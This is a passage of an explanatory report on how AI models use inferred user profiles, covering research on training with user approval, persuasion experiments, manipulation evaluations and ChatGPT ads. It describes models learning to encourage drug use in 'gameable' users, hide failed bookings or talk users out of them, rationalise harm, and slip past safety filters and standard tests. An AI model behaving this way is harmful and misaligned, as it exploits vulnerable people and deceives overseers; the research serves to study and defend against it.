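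These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates that added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and revised the guidance on teenagers and false premises in August 2026, but they list no change to the rules on fairness or political manipulation. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI commits to age-appropriate treatment of users aged 13 to 17, so age is one attribute it expressly wants its models to consider.

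Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It also distinguishes helping users from pleasing them. Claude should consider what the user wants right now, the goal behind the request and any unstated preferences, while respecting the user's right to decide and giving weight to their long-term wellbeing.

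Two of the four criteria appear almost directly in the constitution. Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, and they treat influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. They also give businesses that build on Claude less room than OpenAI's user-level rules seem to. A business can restrict what Claude does, but can't have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. Relying on judgement leaves outsiders with fewer precise rules to check an answer against.

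OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. OpenAI's reason for publishing, given in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can challenge unfairness. But a published rule is little help to a user who can't tell that it was broken. Someone who gets a low salary figure sees only their own answer, not what the model inferred about them or what it would have told somebody else.

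## How training on user approval can teach a model to target vulnerable people

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules against exploiting users, but a model's behaviour also depends on what its training rewards. Companies refine their assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Paid annotators have traditionally supplied the ratings behind these scores, but users can also supply them for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

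*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when some users reward harmful replies. It calls a user gameable if a model can win that user's approval by harmful means. Someone trying to stop gambling, for example, might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells them to keep playing.

### Why selective harm can earn the most approval

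Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that users rate replies out of ten as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Ordinary user (98%) | Gameable user (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 8 | 3 |
| Harmful | 1 | 9 |

A model could follow any of three policies, with these average ratings:

- Always helpful: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
- Always harmful: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16
- Harmful only to gameable users: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

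The selective policy earns a higher average rating than constant helpfulness. The difference is 2% of six points, or 0.12, and it shrinks as gameable users get rarer but never reaches zero. A company that watched only the average rating would conclude that its product had improved slightly.

To gain this advantage, the model must identify gameable users. A harmful reply gains six points if the model guesses right and loses seven if it guesses wrong. By the same break-even rule as for any tailored answer, harm raises the model's average score only if the model is more than about 54% sure that the user is gameable. To get there from 2%, the model would need cues about 57 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else. A model that can't tell its users apart therefore does best by treating them all well, and a more accurate latent profile makes selective harm more rewarding.

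Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a reward changes a model. In the idealised version of the training that they study,

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. If only two replies are possible, training multiplies the odds of the harmful one by e^(β × gap), where the gap is its reward minus the reward of the helpful one. Take β = 1 and a model that starts out giving the harmful reply 1% of the time. With gameable users the gap is +6, and the rate of harmful replies rises to about 80%. With ordinary users the gap is −7, and the rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. The same training has made the model safer for 98% of people and far more dangerous for the rest. A model that never gave the harmful reply in the first place would have nothing for the training to amplify.

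Shapira and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in public reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply. They took a set of questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

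Feedback from users may be worse in this respect than feedback from paid annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own messages will favour agreement more, since they may share any misconception in the message. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses. When the user is the judge, the conversation contains a lot of information about them.

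### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

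They did this in four settings, at first with gameable users only.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
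| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking result doesn't depend on any personal weakness, because no user could see that the tool had failed. It is hard to believe that every user in the therapy setting would reward harmful replies, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others who preferred sound advice.

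Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest proper advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

### How the model recognised gameable users

Each therapy conversation came with notes on the user, supposedly from earlier sessions, which amount to a stored profile. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. One fictional user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, asks whether to take a little to get through his shifts. A model trained with 10% gameable users told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as willing to face what his addiction had done to his family.

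Notes like these almost explicitly identify the users to exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious cues, with gameable users making up half of the population. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gameable users with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it takes longer to learn that harmful behaviour is rewarded.

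Another version had no notes and gave the two groups very similar opening messages. The model struggled to tell them apart after one message but had no trouble after two turns. When the openings were identical, so the model could infer the user's type only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were gameable, the model would lose far more approval from errors at that rate than it gained from gameable users, so it would probably have to be more selective.

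The colour result is the most troubling for oversight because reviewers might check how a model treats people who seem lonely or gullible, but they would not think to check how it treats people who own red football boots.

### What the model's reasoning and standard tests revealed

Williams and colleagues also had trained models write out their reasoning before replying, and prompted them to keep questioning their own motives. The models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely wrote openly about exploiting someone. In the restaurant owner's case, the reasoning was that he needed the drug to keep his job, but it also included his dependence on the chatbot and the aim of keeping him coming back.

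The researchers then tried to rule out any such excuse by writing notes in which thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die in agony if he took the drug. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Some dismissed the doctors, and one misread the notes to mean that he would die *without* the drug. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it appeared even though the training had not included any written reasoning. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it does suggest that asking a model to think before it answers is a poor safeguard, since the model may just produce better excuses.

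Standard tests did no better at exposing the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only on gameable users. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, the scores were indistinguishable from those before training. This would be expected if nothing in the tests resembles a gameable user. Population averages can similarly hide targeted harm.

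### Two safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the feedback training, but it fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models' scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

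The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried basing the veto on a plain instruction, written principles or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

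In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by suggesting other dates or raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this steering, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it counted as deception. The new behaviour is arguably worse from an auditor's point of view, because travellers will eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never suspect that they were talked out of a trip.

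Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They have proved that this works in their idealised setting but have not tested it in training. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and it might not catch a model that talks people out of booking a flight.

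### Limits of the experiment

The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model rating the replies that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether real people who are easily led would reward bad advice so consistently. Some of the settings are also artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the booking tool always fails and people who try something risky are more likely to be pleased afterwards.

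The models were also small. Training on gameable feedback made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful too, including the 27-billion-parameter version, but even that one is far less capable than today's assistants. The basic experiment rewarded only approval, whereas companies combine it with rewards for accuracy and safety. On the other hand, the training method was fairly crude and relied on the model producing harmful replies by chance, so a stronger method might find effective manipulation more easily.

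Repeating the experiment with real vulnerable people would be unethical, so this early result is best read as showing that targeting can emerge without anyone intending it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A few months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

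OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more directly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

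The checks before launch had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as expected given that its training had rewarded it for being liked. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, and later promised to add one and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

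The episode shows that training on approval can pull a deployed model in a harmful direction, but it does not show targeting. OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and reported no comparison between vulnerable users and others. It had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. The breadth of the change probably helped OpenAI notice it within days. If the model had behaved this way with only one user in fifty, far fewer users would have complained, and a general sycophancy test might have missed the behaviour.

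### What later work has added

The most direct evidence on real feedback comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people can leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers built a reward model to predict hearts, trained versions of Llama 3 70B on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

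Giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered the score by 16%. The models became more cheerful and also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

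Other findings are more relevant to vulnerable users than the harmless habit of saying goodbye too often. The reward for hearts tended to conflict with the reward for safety, partly because people rarely react warmly to a refusal, even a justified one. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the models treated vulnerable users differently.

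There is also evidence that real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, which a rating given on the spot can't capture. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage the risky ones.

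Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. Vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, but if the gameable share were that low, the selective policy's advantage in the invented example would fall from 0.12 points to 0.02. Williams and colleagues did not test shares below 2%, and real ratings are sparse and noisy, so training might not pick up such a small advantage.

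El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Dishonest or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Some of the reported increases are large only in relative terms. For example, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The training favoured whatever most of the audience preferred, so it did not reward the models for singling anyone out.

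Current models can exploit a user's weakness when a business gives them a reason to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and customers who differed in one sentence, which said, for example, that money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". Fourteen models pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. One cited a customer's tight finances as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

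These models were following an instruction, so the study doesn't show that training on approval taught them to exploit people. But it is relevant to using language models as filters. When Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to pick out exploitative replies, their average accuracy was at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on.

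Training on live feedback has other weaknesses. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a few malicious users can plant false information in a model's answers to everyone by rating its replies strategically. Cursor, which trains its programming model on signals from live use, warns that models readily learn to cheat for reward in this kind of training. Neither result concerns vulnerable people, and none of these later studies tested whether real users' approval teaches a model to target them. To find out, a company would have to compare how its model treats vulnerable users and other users before and after such training.

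## Whether knowing the user makes a model more persuasive

Real people may be harder to influence than Williams and colleagues' simulated users, and knowing their age, politics or worries may not make a model much more persuasive. Researchers have tested whether it does by having models try to change people's minds with and without a profile of them. The results conflict, partly because "the effect of personalised AI" can mean three different things.

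Suppose an experiment measures how strongly people agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people have no conversation, some talk to a model that has no profile of them, and some talk to a model that has one. Then:

- AI effect = average agreement after an untailored conversation − average agreement after no conversation
- Tailoring effect = average agreement after a tailored conversation − average agreement after an untailored one
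- Tailoring effect on susceptible people = the same difference, but only among people who are unusually easy to influence

If the untailored model moves people by 9 points and the tailored one by 9.5, the profile contributes only half a point, though it is still accurate to report that personalised AI moved people by 9.5 points.

### Early experiments with written messages

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages about consumer products, politics and health to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found the matched messages more persuasive than generic ones, and matching also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate.

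Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) instead gave GPT-4 people's self-reported demographics and politics, and had it argue about political issues. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them made no significant difference, according to the summary in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). These two experiments differed in both topic and kind of profile, so they left open which difference mattered.

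### GPT-4 in debates

The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the final version of Salvi's study. In it, 900 Americans took part in 600 ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also instructed to use these details to be more convincing.

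Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
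| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) credits all of it to personalisation. Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of the profile, which raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). This was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).

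GPT-4's style was about the same with and without the profile. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. In the debate on uniforms, for example, it might have mentioned the cost of clothes to someone who was out of work. On the topics where people tend to hold the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with a profile no longer had a significant advantage over a human opponent.

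### Personalisation compared with other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a far smaller effect from tailoring. In the study, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, so the results are in points.

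The researchers tried three ways of personalising: adding the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it to the model's instructions, training models on past conversations together with demographic and political details, and using a reward model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The table compares the average result with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Post-training is another term for assistant training.

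| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

These figures come from different comparisons, so the ranking is only approximate. But the 95% interval for personalisation is 0.22 to 0.64, and none of the three methods produced a gain of more than one point. A campaign that wanted to change opinions would do better to have its chatbot present more facts than to buy data on voters.

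Those facts may not be true. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In political persuasion, inaccurate claims may therefore be a bigger problem than models exploiting user profiles.

### Why the results differ

Some positive results disappear once researchers add a proper control group. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for political candidates and policies. In three experiments every participant got personalised replies, and personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy in an analysis done afterwards. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) report in *Personalized to Persuade* that a fourth experiment, which included people who got untailored replies, found no significant difference. Similarly,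 in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), AI arguments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, whether or not the model had tailored them.

The length of the argument may also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of the three stages of a debate, so it had to choose which points to make. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and one of them was likely to suit the user even without a profile. If so, a profile would help most when a model can say only a little. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

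Researchers also disagree about what a useful profile contains. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that demographics should help only if they matter to how the person sees themselves, and that personality or moral values should work better. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* presents their more favourable reading of the evidence, that individualised messages generally do better than generic ones. Their argument about profiles would explain why Matz's messages worked and those of Hackenburg and Margetts did not. It fits the debate experiment less well, since basic demographics gave GPT-4 an advantage there.

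Tailoring can also make a model less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people a fictional scenario in which experts recommend setting aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. For some participants, it related the arguments to their job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might have read about flood barriers in hospital terms. This tailored version was less persuasive than the neutral one. A warm tone with praise and emojis also reduced persuasion, although combining warmth with tailoring made up for the loss. In all four versions, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, so the model hardly needed a profile to change their minds.

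Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can make it less persuasive than not tailoring it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two experiments with 658 and 642 people. Appeals tailored to a correct profile did better in only one experiment, and appeals tailored to a false profile did worse than generic ones. The break-even rule for helpful tailoring therefore also applies to persuasion.

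The subject probably matters too. Most of the weak results concern politics, where the same evidence is relevant to most people. Consumer choices depend more on taste, and someone who loves crime novels has a good reason to respond to a pitch that mentions that interest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies that compared models with human persuaders. The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, though none was significant on its own. The analysis covers few studies and doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

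### When the model has to work out the profile itself

In most of these experiments, the model received a profile that participants had filled in themselves. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared a model given information about its target with one that had to find it out. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. It either saw what the target knew and valued or had to ask or guess.

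When the target was a program that made only rational choices, o3 succeeded in 65% of games with this information and 6% without it. With human targets, who played a role with assigned values, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without the information and did not do significantly better with it. Only 78 of o3's games with people remained after exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Against the program, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, an approach that failed with a strictly rational target but seems to work well enough on people.

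In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models argued with simulated clients, and a judge model rated them significantly more persuasive when they had the client's full profile. Simulated people may exaggerate the value of a profile, because real people are less consistent than a character written from one and can be persuaded by arguments unrelated to it. Researchers who test for tailored manipulation on simulated users should confirm the results with humans.

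*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a profile that the model infers for itself. In the experiment, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and discussed their opinions with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size from hidden sensors. It had to infer the person's state from these signals and adapt its tone without mentioning them. People moved towards the model's position in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

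That is a large difference, but the study was very small, and the model received the instruction to adapt only when it also received the measurements. The researchers did not check whether it read people's emotions correctly. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, and this more assertive style may explain the difference. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that reading someone's body makes a model twice as persuasive.

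Models also tailor their arguments without being told to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in their study as sponsored, then had 2,012 American readers choose one e-book. When a chatbot merely listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them.

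The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose their own tactics. They personalised descriptions of sponsored books 65 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. Personalisation was associated with an 11.8-point higher chance that the shopper chose a sponsored book. Because the models decided when to personalise, this association may partly reflect which shoppers were easier to persuade. Warnings about rival books, which don't require knowing anything about the shopper, had a stronger association, at 20.9 points.

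### Memory over five days

A single conversation may be too short for a profile to have much effect. *Tailored to you*, a trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey about the user, and a third's had neither. The chatbots gave advice and had no hidden goal, so the trial concerns everyday influence more than deliberate persuasion.

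People felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed, but mostly because they kept using it. People whose chatbot had either kind of profile felt no closer to it than the control group did. In a separate task, people with a personalised chatbot were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI. The group with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this finding was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

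On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the control group. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so knowledge of the user can't explain that group's result. Its instructions on how to personalise may have made it seem presumptuous.

In an exploratory analysis, the amount of personal information in people's messages rose faster in the group with memory. People may therefore tell a chatbot with memory more about themselves, even if memory doesn't make it more persuasive at first. This could matter more over months than over five days.

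### Susceptible people and small averages

The average effect of 0.43 points in Hackenburg's study could mean that personalisation moved almost everyone by about half a point, which would hardly matter to any individual. It could also mean that personalisation moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else (0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43), which would be alarming.

Smaller experiments have little chance of finding such a group. With 150 debates for each kind of opponent, Salvi and colleagues would have had about three such people in each condition. Recruitment also makes this harder, because these studies mostly rely on adults who sign up for paid online research. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed a writing test. Children and people in a crisis are largely missing, although they are among the users whom exploitation would harm most.

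Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Both figures measure the AI's total effect, not the effect of personalisation alone. Part of the difference arises because people who already agree have less room to move. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points. Initial disagreement is therefore a poor stand-in for the gullibility or dependence that made users exploitable in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

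### Developers' manipulation evaluations

AI companies also test whether their own models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro is among the largest, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the model a hidden goal of promoting a policy, an investment or a health supplement. They instructed one version to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version the goal alone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

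The researchers measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they did not. But the two versions were about equally effective on policy, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much influence a model has, although the tactics may be objectionable in themselves.

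The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. So a company can't safely assume that a model that fails to manipulate people on one subject or in one country will also fail on other subjects or in other countries.

The evaluation compares a model against information cards, so it measures the AI effect. Its main limitation for studying tailored manipulation is that it doesn't compare a model that has a user profile with one that doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. A good result wouldn't rule out the selective behaviour that training on user approval can produce.

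### What experiments with supplied profiles leave out

Most of the experiments supply the model with a profile, usually an accurate one, and instruct the model to use it. They therefore show what happens when someone deliberately uses personal data to persuade. They are less informative about latent profiles, which a model forms on its own, may get wrong, and may act on without any instruction.

The control groups are another problem, because a model without a supplied profile can still infer a participant's politics or education from their messages. These experiments therefore measure what a supplied profile adds to the latent profile that the model already has. If a model can infer most of the useful information within a few messages, a survey will add little, even if the latent profile makes the model much more persuasive. In Hackenburg's study, for example, the simplest form of personalisation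 gave the model the participant's reasons for their opinion, which many participants would have stated in the conversation anyway.

To measure the effect of the latent profile itself, researchers could use steering to suppress or replace what a model has inferred about a real person, such as their age, and test whether the model becomes less persuasive. As a control, they would also need to make equally large changes to unrelated activations, in case any interference makes the model argue badly. With a closed model, they could instead rewrite each message to remove cues about the writer while keeping the argument. None of the experiments described here used either method.

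Researchers could study vulnerable people more safely by giving the model a harmless goal, such as persuading them to go for a short walk. That would show whether the model can find and use a person's weak points, but not whether it would do so for a harmful purpose.

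## How companies can profit from inferred profiles

A company can make money from knowing its users even if that knowledge hardly makes its model more persuasive. Showing someone a product they already want takes little persuasion, and an extra fraction of a cent per message adds up over a billion users. The table lists the main ways to make money from profiles and how far companies had taken each by early December 2026.

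| Route | Profile it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ads chosen from chats | Mostly a stored profile and product classifiers | Documented at OpenAI and Meta |
| Sponsored recommendations inside answers | Latent profile | Works in experiments; OpenAI rules it out for ChatGPT |
| Sales chats that open from an ad | Latent profile | OpenAI is testing them |
| Individual prices | Stored profile, or a latent one if the model makes the offer | Possible |
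| Longer use | Latent profile, perhaps with saved memories | Possible; OpenAI promises not to pursue it |
| Sale of conversation data | Stored profile | Documented at Character.AI, awaiting court approval |

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer for people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US.

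OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists what the company may use to choose an ad. For everyone, this includes the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. If personalisation is on, it also includes past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can switch personalisation off, and OpenAI did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

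In the list, the current conversation includes ChatGPT's own personalised replies, so the latent profile can influence the ads. If ChatGPT infers that a user attending a wedding is a woman and recommends dresses, the ad system can use the word "dresses" from the reply, even though nobody has recorded a guess about the user's sex.

A second language model also helps select ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, while a model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates. Filters then remove unsuitable ads, and an auction determines which one appears and what it costs. The nominating model presumably forms its own latent profile of the user, since it has to infer what they might buy.

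OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the textbook version, an ad's score is its bid per click multiplied by the probability of a click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. OpenAI's own formula may differ, but invented numbers show why a good profile is worth money:

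- A shoe shop bids $5 and has a 1% chance of a click, for a score of 0.05. A bookshop bids $3 and has a 2% chance, for a score of 0.06.
- The bookshop wins and pays $2.50 per click (0.05 / 0.02), so OpenAI earns 5 cents on average each time it shows the ad.
- If better knowledge of users raises both click rates by half, the price per click stays at $2.50, but OpenAI earns 7.5 cents per showing.

Under its US privacy policy of 30 April 2026, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what users bought, which it uses to measure how well ads work (PPC Land, 2026). Advertisers can upload lists of customers' e-mail addresses or phone numbers to target those customers with a campaign, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. A list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it (PPC Land, 2026), so advertisers cannot use one to target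 a single person or a small group.

### What OpenAI promises about its ads

OpenAI promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it won't sell user data to advertisers, and that advertisers won't see chats, memories or personal details. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it knows or predicts belong to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Its ad policies also exclude some conversations involving personal hardship or emotional vulnerability.

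To keep these promises, OpenAI has to infer sensitive things about people. Before it can withhold an ad from a teenager or someone in distress, it must guess the person's age or emotional state, using the same product classifiers that make targeting possible.

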